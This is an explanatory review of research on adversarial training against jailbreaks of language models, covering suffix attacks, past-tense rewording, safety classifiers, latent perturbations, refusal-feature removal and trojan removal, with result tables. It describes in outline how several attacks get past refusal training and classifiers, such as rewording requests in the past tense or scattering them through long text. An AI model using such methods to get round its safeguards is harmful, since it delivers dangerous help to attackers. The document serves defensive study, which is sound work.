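*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, was an early attempt to make a language model reliable by training it on attacks. The task, kept deliberately simple, was to continue a three-sentence story excerpt with one more sentence in which nobody is injured. One language model wrote candidate sentences, and a smaller one, the classifier, rejected any that it scored as describing an injury. The system failed when the classifier accepted a sentence in which someone was injured.

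They attacked the classifier in three rounds and retrained it after each:

- Contractors wrote injurious sentences that the classifier accepted.
- GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, paraphrased the successful ones.
- Contractors edited text with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the injury score.

Each attack example added to the training set replaced an ordinary one, so the set stayed at 166,210 examples. Any improvement therefore came from the kind of examples rather than their number.

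With the tool, contractors took 13 minutes on average to find a failure in the original classifier and 26 minutes in the final one. Without it, they took 20 and 44 minutes. The doubling is a small gain when an attacker needs only one success, and it mostly reflects an attack the final classifier had already seen, since it had trained on tool-assisted edits. There was some transfer too, because the time rose with each successive classifier, including those trained only on handwritten examples and paraphrases.

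The attack examples also reflected the habits of the people who wrote them. Contractors tended to find borderline failures in the later classifiers, such as a death that the text only implied. When the researchers used the tool with different tricks, they found failures that involved direct injury. Ordinary test data did not reveal these weaknesses, as every version of the classifier missed two or three of the 2,447 injurious continuations in a set of 100,033 story continuations.

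All four versions, including the one with no adversarial training, also rejected about 25% of harmless sentences because the threshold was very strict. That was acceptable for this task because the system could draw another sentence when the filter rejected a good one, and human raters liked the filtered stories as much as the unfiltered ones. A chatbot that wrongly refuses a nurse's question can't replace it with another question.

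### One suffix attack, many families

Mazeika and colleagues applied the same idea to a full chat model with a method called R2D2. They trained a version of Mistral 7B, a small open model, for 500 steps against a pool of 180 GCG suffix attacks. At each step they optimized eight attacks further against the current model, and every 50 steps they replaced a fifth of the pool to keep it varied. Training took 16 hours on eight data-center chips. GCG then succeeded against the trained model 5.9% of the time, compared with about 30% against the next most robust models, Llama 2 7B and 13B.

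Zou and colleagues later tested R2D2 against attacks from several other families, next to a version of Mistral 7B with ordinary refusal training.

| Attack | Ordinary refusal training | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain harmful request) | 57.8% | 16.5% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% |
| Translation | 34.1% | 4.7% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 77.4% | 14.2% |
| AutoDAN (evolved jailbreak text) | 93.4% | 21.1% |
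| Prefilled answers | 95.0% | 46.9% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% |
| TAP, with prompts transferred from another model | 85.8% | 68.7% |

The two models differ in more than adversarial training, and the ordinary one answered most harmful requests without any attack. Some of R2D2's advantage therefore comes from refusing plain requests more often. Comparing R2D2's own results across attacks is more informative. Translation and human-written jailbreaks, which are nothing like a gibberish suffix, worked no better on R2D2 than plain requests did. PAIR and TAP, in which an attacker model rewrites the request, worked about four times as often as plain requests.

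One possible explanation is that R2D2 learned to find the harmful request and ignore the text around it, since every GCG prompt states the request in plain words before the suffix. That would help against human-written jailbreaks, which usually put a plainly worded request inside a role or a story, but it would do little once an attacker model has reworded the request itself. The figures are consistent with this explanation but don't test it.

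Mazeika and colleagues also found that R2D2 improved least against attacks unlike GCG, and concluded that adversarial training may need several diverse attacks to generalize. MixAT and the generated prompts of Hu and colleagues are later attempts to supply that diversity. R2D2 also lost some general ability, scoring 6.0 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and knowledge. The comparable Mistral model scored 6.5 in Mazeika and colleagues' evaluation and 7.6 in Zou and colleagues' evaluation.

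### Harmful requests in the past tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, tested a much simpler change, putting harmful requests in the past tense. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set covering ten kinds of harm, as questions about how people did these things in the past. They made 20 attempts per request, with a fresh rewording each time, and counted a success if any attempt drew a harmful answer. They used GPT-4, Llama-3 70B and a set of fixed rules as judges to score the replies. As a control, they repeated the experiment in the future tense.

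| Model | Direct request (GPT-4 judge) | Past tense (GPT-4 judge) | Past tense (Llama-3 judge) | Past tense (rules) | Future tense (GPT-4 judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 9% | 32% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% | 61% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 47% | 73% | 25% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 74% | 51% | 68% | 59% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6% | 82% | 41% | 70% | 39% |
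| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 66% | 80% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 56% | 79% | 94% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 50% | 77% | 45% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 50% | 82% | 56% |

The 20 attempts account for some but not most of the increase, since a single past-tense attempt already succeeded 57% of the time on GPT-4o.

The judges' estimates of how often the attack worked differed widely. For R2D2, the GPT-4 judge's estimate is 42 percentage points higher than the Llama-3 judge's. The GPT-4 judge ranks R2D2 as the most vulnerable model, while the Llama-3 judge ranks GPT-4o mini first, followed by GPT-4o and then R2D2. The rule-based judge is the least reliable of the three. It counted 34% of GPT-4o mini's replies to direct requests as jailbreaks, while the other two judges each counted 1%. All three judges found that past-tense requests succeeded more often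 than direct ones on every model, so only the size of the weakness is in doubt.

On most models, the attack almost always worked for hacking, fraud and economic harm. It worked less well for harassment, disinformation and sexual content, perhaps because those requests contain telltale words in any tense. It was also less effective for very specific requests, such as a poem praising a particular event.

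OpenAI's GPT-4o resisted GCG, a known and elaborate attack, much better than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo did, but it was more vulnerable to simple past-tense requests. According to the Llama-3 judge, GCG suffixes optimized on another model succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% of requests to GPT-4o. Past-tense requests succeeded 47% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% of the time on GPT-4o.

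The past tense was much more effective than the future tense on most models, so rewording alone doesn't explain the result. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that models may treat questions about history as more innocent, or that refusal data may contain more requests about hypothetical future events. The exception is R2D2, on which the future tense worked almost as well according to GPT-4 and better according to the other two judges (65% against 56%, and 87% against 79%). Almost any rewording seems to be enough for R2D2, as its results on PAIR and TAP suggest.

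The o1 models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI trained that reasoning on its usage policies. In summaries of their reasoning, the models often acknowledged that a past-tense request might be harmful, then answered because it was about history. But many of their answers were vaguer than those of other models and less useful to an attacker. The filters in front of these models blocked 78% of present-tense requests but only 27% of past-tense ones.

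Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite studies in which safety training in English did generalize to other languages. They propose that a model represents the same sentence similarly in two languages but has to distinguish tenses because they differ in meaning. If so, how far training on an attack example generalizes depends on which inputs the model already treats as equivalent. A developer can't tell which those are from the text alone, because a change of tense looks much smaller to a person than a change of language.

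### What 394 examples fixed

Andriushchenko and Flammarion then tested whether more coverage would close the gap. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, mixed with varying proportions of ordinary conversations. They kept the other 50 harmful requests for testing and measured over-refusal with 100 harmless requests on similar topics.

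| Refusals in the training mix | Ordinary conversations (approximate) | Past-tense attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 900 | 0% | 61% |

Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples cut the attack's success rate from 74% to zero, even for harmful requests that were not in the fine-tuning data. The model learned something general about past-tense requests, which counts in favor of data coverage and against the idea that an attack example protects only against near copies of itself.

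But this test doesn't meet the strict definition of an unseen family, because GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote both the training and test rewordings with the same instructions. The original failure is better evidence about unseen families. Before the fix, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused every direct request in the test, according to GPT-4, but its refusal training did not carry over to requests reworded in the past tense. Nobody could write the 394 examples until someone had discovered that gap.

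The fix also made the model refuse more harmless requests. When refusals made up 5% of the training mix, it refused 22% of them, up from 3%. Every run used the same number of attack examples, so the difference in over-refusal came from how much ordinary data diluted them. The 2% mix looks like a better trade-off, with 24% attack success and 6% over-refusal. Llama-3 8B, the most robust model in the study, had 27% attack success and 19% over-refusal. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect more data to improve the trade-off further. A harder test would use harmless questions about history, since a model could also have learned to refuse requests just because they are in the past tense.

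### Transfer from one suffix attack to the next

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) measured transfer more systematically, mostly on classifiers. They fine-tuned models with 7.6 million to about 12 billion weights on tasks such as spotting spam, then attacked them by adding tokens to the input. In each round of adversarial training, they generated 200 new attacks on the current model, added them to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data.

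Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On the spam task, the GCG attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion weights than against one with 124 million. Five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation.

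Howe and colleagues then changed the attack after training on GCG suffixes:

- BEAST, a weaker attack that builds its suffix one token at a time, lost much of its success against models of every size.
- When GCG inserted its tokens 90% of the way through the text, large models kept most of their robustness. Small models improved slowly or stopped improving.
- When GCG put its tokens at the start of the text, no model of any size was reliably robust.

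The transfer to BEAST is limited evidence of generalization because BEAST and GCG belong to the same family of attacks, which search for a suffix. The prefix attack used the same search program as the training attack and differed only in where it put the tokens. Larger models could handle a wider range of changes, but even they could not handle a move from the end of the text to the beginning. Howe and colleagues ran the prefix test only once per model because it took a lot of compute, and spotting spam is very different from refusing a harmful request. The result is therefore a reason to suspect a similar weakness in language models that refuse harmful requests, but not a reliable measure of it.

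They also asked who gains when both sides spend more. Suppose a defender multiplies the computation spent on adversarial training by $k$. To keep the same success rate, an attacker must multiply theirs by about

$$k^{s}$$

where $s$ is the slope of the trend on a logarithmic plot. In the experiments $s$ was below 1 for every model size. If $s$ were 0.5, a defender who spent four times as much would force the attacker to spend only twice as much. Larger models started from a better position, however, and Howe and colleagues think that defenders could gain the advantage if models keep growing and the trend continues. The slope was worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one in training.

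### Short suffixes against long ones

Training on short adversarial suffixes can help a model resist longer ones. Longer suffixes make stronger attacks but take more computing time to find. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* that to defend against suffixes of length $M$, it is enough to train on suffixes whose length grows in proportion to $\sqrt{M}$.

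Their proof concerns a much simpler system. A transformer with a single linear attention layer reads $N$ worked examples, each a point $x$ with $d$ coordinates and a label $y = w \cdot x$, and predicts the label of a new point. The vector $w$ changes from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer it from the examples. The attacker appends $M$ further examples and may shift each of their points by a limited distance, which stands in for choosing the tokens of a suffix. If training used $M_{\text{train}}$ shifted points and the attack uses $M_{\text{test}}$, the expected error is at most

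$$A + B\left(\frac{N M_{\text{test}}}{M_{\text{train}}^2}\right)^2$$

Here $B$ is a constant, and $A$ grows no faster than $d + d^2/N$. Only the second term depends on the length of the attack. If the attacker increases the number of shifted points from 30 to 120, the defender can keep that term the same by increasing its own number from 10 to 20, because $30/10^2$ and $120/20^2$ are both 0.3.

This guarantee is weak. In its exact form, the bound is never lower than $2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)$, where $\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)$ is the average squared length of $x$. A model that ignored its prompt and always answered zero would have an error of $\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)$ under any attack, which is at most a quarter of the bound. The theorem describes how the bound grows with the length of the attack, but it doesn't show that the trained model predicts well.

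The experiments are more persuasive. Fu and colleagues trained five open chat models of about 7 or 8 billion weights on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. Training on 20-token suffixes lowered the success of attacks of up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every experiment. This training took about 12 to 14 hours per model, versus 18 to 20 hours for 50-token suffixes. For GCG, the success rate rose with $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ on all five models, with correlations above 0.7.

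For two other suffix attacks, the search methods BEAST and GCQ, the correlation was significant on only some of the models. Fu and colleagues suggest that training on a single attack may not generalize well to others. Two further suffix attacks almost never worked after training, so there was little variation in their success rates to correlate.

Training on suffix attacks also weakened two attacks that use no suffix. The success rate of DeepInception, which sets the request inside nested fiction, fell from 76% to 0% on Vicuna-7B and from 89% to 0% on Qwen2.5-7B after training on 20-token suffixes. PAIR's success rate fell from 84% to between 42% and 55% on Vicuna, depending on the suffix length used in training, and from 71% to between 17% and 26% on Qwen. Longer training suffixes did not help further against PAIR.

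Training on suffixes can protect against rewritten requests, and it protected Qwen far more than R2D2's results would suggest. How much protection carries over evidently depends on the model and the details of training. The models lost some quality on everyday instructions. Over-refusal could explain part of the drop in PAIR's success, but quality on everyday instructions is a poor measure of it.

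### Learning from attacks as they appear

Developers do not need to foresee every attack if they can learn from new ones quickly. Peng, Michael and colleagues call this approach "jailbreak rapid response" in *Rapid Response* (2024). The developer watches for new jailbreaks, uses a language model to generate many variants of the few observed, and updates the defense with them. In their tests, fine-tuning a separate guard model this way substantially reduced the success of jailbreaks both like and unlike the observed ones, but modestly increased refusals of harmless requests. The variants were important for generalizing from so few examples.

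This method is designed to shorten the time an attack family works, not to stop it the first time it appears, and it depends on somebody noticing the attack. That may be good enough for harms that require many separate answers over weeks. It is less reassuring where one leaked answer does lasting damage, or where attackers keep a working jailbreak to themselves.

Developers, including those of Claude and Llama 3, already commonly collect successful attacks and train the chat model to refuse them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, point out that this training leaves models open to GCG and to many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a long prompt with examples of harmful answers. In their early experiments at Anthropic, Claude's developer, fine-tuning on successful attacks did not generalize reliably, for instance from ordinary text to code. They instead trained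 separate classifiers on much broader data.

### Training data from written rules

A constitutional classifier starts from a list of rules in plain language. For chemical weapons, the rules permit explaining high-school chemistry and forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals. Sharma and colleagues turned such rules into training data in several steps:

1. A language model without refusal training writes requests in every permitted and forbidden category, and then answers them.
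2. Automatic transformations vary the results by translating them, paraphrasing them, or applying known jailbreak techniques, alone or in combination.
3. A language model reads descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and writes new attacks, including long ones and ones that take several turns.
4. One classifier learns to judge prompts. Another judges the reply while the chat model is writing it and can stop it at any token.

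The classifiers are external filters, so they aren't a direct alternative to R2D2, but they show how much broad data can achieve when the only task is to recognize harm.

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype against human attackers. They invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a dangerous field, and offered up to $15,000 for one. About 183 actively participated, spending an estimated 4,700 hours in total. None of the strategies in their 113 reports drew answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. The most successful strategies mostly exploited the grading, by rewording questions until they were nearly harmless or by drawing out very long answers that happened to score points.

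The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, too much for practical use. An improved version, with a longer list of permitted topics and more varied training data, raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. Running the classifiers increased computation by about 24%.

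Sharma and colleagues ran an automated test of the improved version on 5,681 jailbreak attempts, built from techniques and transformations that they had not used to transform the training data. The success rate fell from 86% to under 5%. This is among the best evidence that broad coverage can protect against unseen attacks, but it does not meet the strict definition, because they chose the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in a jailbreak dataset that included the held-out attempts. People also did not get to attack this version as they had attacked the prototype, so no single system had yet shown both low over-refusal and resistance to human attackers.

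In the same study, Sharma and colleagues also tested coverage more directly. They varied the amount of training data and the number of transformations, then compared how many attacks the classifiers caught at a fixed false-alarm rate. More data helped substantially, and more transformations generally helped too. Because the false-alarm rate stayed fixed, the classifiers can't have improved just by blocking more of everything.

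### What the next version changed

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Anthropic, reports two weaknesses that emerged when people attacked a practical version of the earlier design. Attackers could get a harmful request past the classifier that judged prompts by scattering it in pieces through a long, harmless text. They could also get past a classifier that checked only the reply by having the model answer in coded language that looked harmless on its own. Such attacks also make the model less capable. On a test of graduate-level science questions, one attack cut Claude Opus 4's score from 74% to 32% and another cut it to 49%. The difference suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce capability less.

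Cunningham and colleagues' first fix was an exchange classifier, a single classifier that sees the prompt and the reply together. To save compute, they then had a lightweight classifier screen every conversation and pass only suspicious ones to a better classifier. People tried to get each system to answer eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got more than five answers with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, and as a universal one if it got answers to all eight questions.

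| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal | Refusals of real traffic | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The final version had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per query, but the counts are small. If it were exactly as vulnerable as the previous generation, and the discoveries were independent, a split at least this favorable to it would still occur about 15% of the time. The test questions and the bounties also changed partway through the series. The two-stage system's count of zero covers only the bounty program. Expert attackers outside the program found universal jailbreaks, using substantial effort and automated tools.

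The refusal rate fell from 44% in the prototype to 0.05%, but most real traffic has nothing to do with dangerous science, so the rate could be much higher among chemists and biologists. The rules also cover a narrow field. To get the same protection against fraud or harassment, a developer would have to separate permitted from forbidden requests in areas where harmful and innocent requests often use the same words.

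Little of the improvement came from more attack examples. The exchange classifier was the old prompt classifier applied to the whole conversation with no special training, and it caught more because it had more text to work with. The final version's first stage is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the chat model's internal activations at each token and so takes almost no compute to run. Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on about a quarter of their data and found that more examples did not improve it.

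Changing the probe's loss did. A harmful conversation usually begins harmlessly, but its label covers the whole of it, so an ordinary loss punishes the probe for correctly scoring the opening as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues instead average the probe's score over the last 16 tokens, call the result $\bar z_t$, and weight the loss at each token by

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

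where $\tau$ controls how sharply the weight concentrates on the highest scores. Tokens that the probe considers harmless then count for very little, while a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation costs a great deal. They tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from attackers whose work they had never used for training. Averaging and weighting each lowered the attack success rate, and the two together lowered it most, to about 1.4%.

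## Does training against attacks inside the network generalize better?

A jailbreak changes the prompt, but it succeeds only if the change alters the network's activations in the right way. Continuous and latent adversarial training perturb the network's internal vectors directly instead of changing the prompt. In published experiments, this usually protects a model well against suffix attacks it never trained on. It protects less reliably against requests that an attacker model has rewritten, and some of that protection makes the model much less useful.

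### One training step

Let $h = f(x)$ be the activations that the lower part of the network, $f$, passes to the upper part when the prompt is $x$. One step of training then goes as follows:

1. Choose the layer where $f$ ends, and run a harmful request through $f$. In continuous adversarial training, this layer is the token embeddings.
2. Use projected gradient descent, as for images, to find a perturbation $\delta$, no longer than $\epsilon$, that makes the harmful answer as likely as possible.
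3. Keep $\delta$ fixed and update the weights so that the model refuses when the upper part receives $h + \delta$. Train on ordinary conversations as well, without any perturbation.

The perturbations are only for training. The finished model runs without them.

For a small example, suppose the upper part is a linear readout with weights $w = (3, 4)$ and the model refuses when $w \cdot h$ is positive. A request with activations $h = (0.4, 0.2)$ has a margin of $3 \times 0.4 + 4 \times 0.2 = 2$, so the model refuses it. The most damaging perturbation points directly against the weights, whose length is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.5, the worst-case margin is

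$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le 0.5} w \cdot (h + \delta) = 2 - 0.5 \times 5 = -0.5$$

The perturbation $(-0.3, -0.4)$ achieves this, and the model answers under it. To withstand every perturbation of this size, the model needs an ordinary margin above 2.5.

Halving the weights wouldn't help, because the margin and the damage would both halve. Doubling every activation would raise the worst-case margin to 1.5, but only because a perturbation of 0.5 would be smaller relative to the activations. A model can therefore become more robust to perturbations within a fixed bound without getting any better at recognizing harm.

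### What an internal perturbation can stand for

*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) argues that a network's representations become more compressed and abstract through its layers. Many differently worded prompts may then produce similar activations. If several attacks move a request's activations in roughly the same direction, training against one perturbation in that direction covers all of them, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

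This only works for attacks that move the activations by less than $\epsilon$ at the chosen layer. An adversarial suffix also adds tokens, so its activations don't line up one-to-one with those of the original request. The idea that this training covers attacks on the prompt is a hypothesis about how models represent prompts, and it needs to be tested experimentally.

There are finitely many prompts but a continuum of possible activations, so most of the internal states that an attack inside the network can reach are ones no prompt produces. Attacking without a prompt can be useful. In Hubinger's example of a model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, an adversary inside the network could, without knowing the factors, produce the internal signal they would set off. But training against states that no prompt produces can also make a model less useful in order to prevent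 failures that could never happen.

### Early tests with trojans and held-out attacks

Casper and colleagues tested latent adversarial training on three tasks, using untargeted perturbations, which push the model away from the right output without aiming at a particular wrong one. They first planted bad examples in the training data to implant trojans, hidden behaviors that a specific trigger sets off. They then fine-tuned on clean data with perturbations to the input (for text, the token embeddings), perturbations to a hidden layer, or random perturbations. Each method produced many models with different trade-offs between ordinary and robust performance, so they compared the methods by the area under each one's curve of best trade-offs.

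- In image classification, they tested on 18 kinds of attack that they had not used in training. Latent training improved the area for these attacks by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. The advantage was also 68% for trojans triggered by a patch on the image, but only 1.5% for those triggered by natural features. Ordinary adversarial training left most of the models more vulnerable to the new attacks than before.
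- In text classification, they used the injury-detection data of Ziegler and colleagues, including its human-written attacks. Here the advantage was about 1%, for both attacks and trojans.
- In text generation, they trained Llama 2 7B to stop producing undesirable text. Latent training did better than embedding training on one dataset and about equally well on another. For removing trojans, each method won on one dataset, although the trojans were the same.

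In some text-generation runs, training without the trigger made the model more likely to produce the trojan's hidden response. This happened with all three kinds of perturbation.

The study's large gains were on images, and it did not test jailbreaks. For language models, it is mainly evidence that perturbing a hidden layer can work, but the results depend heavily on the task and settings.

### Perturbing the embeddings

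Xhonneux and colleagues tested continuous adversarial training (CAT) against jailbreaks. They trained on plain harmful requests, using ten search steps per perturbation and the toward, away and utility terms described earlier. CAT took about 700 times fewer passes through the network than R2D2.

They also tried a second loss, CAPO, which needs no ordinary conversations. Let $p_0$ be the original model, $y$ the safe answer and $\hat{y}$ the harmful one. CAPO computes

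$$s = \log\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)}{p_0(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta)}{p_0(\hat{y} \mid x)}$$

and minimizes $\left(s - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$. With $\beta = 0.25$, the target for $s$ is 2. The model should then favor the safe answer over the harmful one, while under attack, by $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the ratio the original model had without an attack. Overshooting the target also raises the loss, which discourages the model from drifting toward refusing everything.

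The table gives the share of harmless requests that each model answered and the success rates of four attacks. The last attack fills the prompt with examples of compliant answers.

| Model | Harmless requests answered | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Compliant examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 97.5% | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 85% |
| with CAT | 65% | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 0% |
| with CAPO | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17.5% |
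| Gemma 2B | 100% | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 42% |
| with CAT | 100% | 5% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| with CAPO | 100% | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 100% |
| with CAT | 100% | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 0% |
| Zephyr 7B with R2D2 | 42.5% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 42.5% |

GCG's success rate fell sharply on every model, even though none was trained on adversarial suffixes. PAIR was much harder to stop. CAT didn't lower its success rate on Phi-3-Mini and lowered it only a little on Mistral, whereas CAPO reduced it to zero on Phi-3-Mini. CAPO uses the same kind of perturbations as CAT but a different loss, so changing the loss made a large difference on that model. The test used only 40 harmful requests, so each one accounts for 2.5 percentage points and small differences mean little.

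Xhonneux and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma and Phi-3-Mini with CAPO's loss but no perturbations. GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 points on Gemma and rose by 2.5 points on Phi-3-Mini. The protection against GCG therefore came from the perturbations, not from the loss alone or from extra training on refusals.

R2D2 answered fewer than half of the harmless requests. It refused "Tell me a story" but told one when asked politely, evidently because its harmful training requests were mostly blunt commands. Gemma and Mistral avoided this problem when trained with CAT on the same harmful requests, but Phi-3-Mini did not.

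### Aiming at a harmful answer from four layers

Casper and colleagues had suggested perturbations that aim at a specific harmful output. Sheshadri and colleagues built this version, targeted latent adversarial training. The adversary minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = -\log P(\hat{y} \mid h+\delta) - \log\big(1 - P(y \mid h+\delta)\big)$$

which makes the harmful answer $\hat{y}$ likely and the refusal $y$ unlikely. The model minimizes the same expression with $y$ and $\hat{y}$ swapped.

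The away term here is $-\log(1 - P(\hat{y}))$, whereas CAT uses $\log P(\hat{y})$. Once the harmful answer's probability has fallen to 0.001, the term here is only about 0.001, so lowering the probability further barely reduces the loss. CAT's term has no lower bound, so Xhonneux and colleagues had to add a cutoff. They had tried $-\log(1 - P(\hat{y}))$ but could not find a model that was both robust and useful. Sheshadri and colleagues used it successfully, so the best loss seems to depend on the rest of the setup.

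For Llama-3 8B, they perturbed the embeddings and layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, with a separate bound for each layer. On ordinary conversations, a penalty kept the model's predictions close to the original's. They compared the result with refusal training without perturbations:

| Attack | Original | Refusal training | With embedding and latent perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain harmful request) | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
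| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilled answers | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt (searches for tokens) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

Training with perturbations added almost no over-refusal. The model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests, compared with 100% for the other two. Its MMLU score was 61.3%, compared with 63.9% for refusal training alone. The extra protection extended to prefilled answers, even though the perturbations were applied only to the prompt.

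This comparison can't separate the effect of perturbing the hidden layers from that of perturbing the embeddings, because the researchers did both during training. On Llama 2 7B, where they also trained with embedding perturbations alone, the combination was the most robust on average. They could still jailbreak the Llama-3 model with handwritten prompts, such as one that presented a request as a history question for school. This resembles the past-tense weakness that Andriushchenko and Flammarion found in models with ordinary safety training.

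Trojans offer a stricter test, since the defender may know what kind of harm to expect but not the trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models with implanted triggers and fine-tuned them to prefer harmless answers, without using the triggers. A separate model scored the replies, giving safer ones higher scores. When the trigger was present, one model scored −12.9 before training, −8.7 after ordinary fine-tuning and 2.7 after fine-tuning with latent perturbations. Latent training worked far better than ordinary fine-tuning on all five models, with no clear harm to their behavior when the trigger was absent. Training with perturbations that push a model toward the harmful answer can evidently reduce a failure without using its trigger, although a trojan's fixed trigger is a simpler target than an open-ended range of jailbreaks.

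It is less clear whether latent training removes harmful capabilities, as Sheshadri and colleagues had hoped it would. In a separate experiment, they trained models to forget hazardous knowledge of biology and hacking, then retrained them on two of the forgotten examples. On average, this restored 75% of the lost performance after ordinary unlearning and 60% after unlearning with latent perturbations, so much of the knowledge was still easy to recover.

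### Removing the refusal direction

The search for a perturbation takes time, and Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, propose to replace it with a direction that is easy to compute. They average the activations at the last token of many harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract:

$$r = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}$$

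This difference, the refusal feature, helps determine whether the model refuses. To remove it, divide $r$ by its length to get $\hat{r}$ and subtract the part of $h$ that lies along it:

$$h' = h - (\hat{r} \cdot h)\,\hat{r}$$

If $\hat{r}$ pointed along the weights in the linear example, it would be $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $\hat{r} \cdot h$ would be 0.4. The new activations would be $(0.16, -0.12)$, with a margin of 0, so no evidence of harm would remain in the readout.

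Yu and colleagues measured how GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human-written jailbreaks moved the activations of three models. Successful attacks of all four kinds moved the activations toward the harmless side, and this movement aligned much more closely with the refusal feature than with a random direction. Resetting the feature to its usual value for harmful requests stopped almost all of these attacks. These results support the idea that one internal change can stand in for many attack prompts. The reset is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because strengthening a feature that controls refusal might also block attacks that work in some other way.

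They also found that the refusal feature from the last few layers did more damage than most of 99 random directions. They conclude that it approximates the worst perturbation, but 99 random directions are a weak comparison in a space of thousands of dimensions, and a gradient search could find a considerably more damaging perturbation.

ReFAT trains the model to refuse harmful requests while removing the refusal feature on some passes. It recalculates the feature every four steps because the model's representations change during training. ReFAT doesn't need a gradient search, so it uses about a tenth of the compute of continuous or latent adversarial training.

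The table's first column of figures shows the share of harmless XSTest requests that each model answered, and the rest show attack success rates. The last column is for an attack that removes the refusal feature directly.

| Model and training | XSTest answered | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Human-written | Feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, refusal training | 96.4% | 28.3% | 29.1% | 1.5% | 7.2% | 50.8% |
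| Llama-3 8B, CAT | 96.6% | 11.8% | 16.1% | 0.8% | 8.0% | 36.5% |
| Llama-3 8B, targeted latent | 98.0% | 9.1% | 20.7% | 0.1% | 6.3% | 45.0% |
| Llama-3 8B, ReFAT | 97.6% | 13.3% | 11.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B, refusal training | 88.4% | 57.5% | 43.4% | 50.1% | 15.3% | 70.0% |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 83.6% | 19.9% | 45.7% | 32.4% | 10.1% | 67.2% |
| Mistral 7B, ReFAT | 88.4% | 16.6% | 21.8% | 28.5% | 6.5% | 21.1% |
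| Gemma 7B, refusal training | 88.4% | 54.7% | 29.5% | 11.8% | 9.9% | 44.2% |
| Gemma 7B, CAT | 87.9% | 14.9% | 14.8% | 9.1% | 9.4% | 64.4% |
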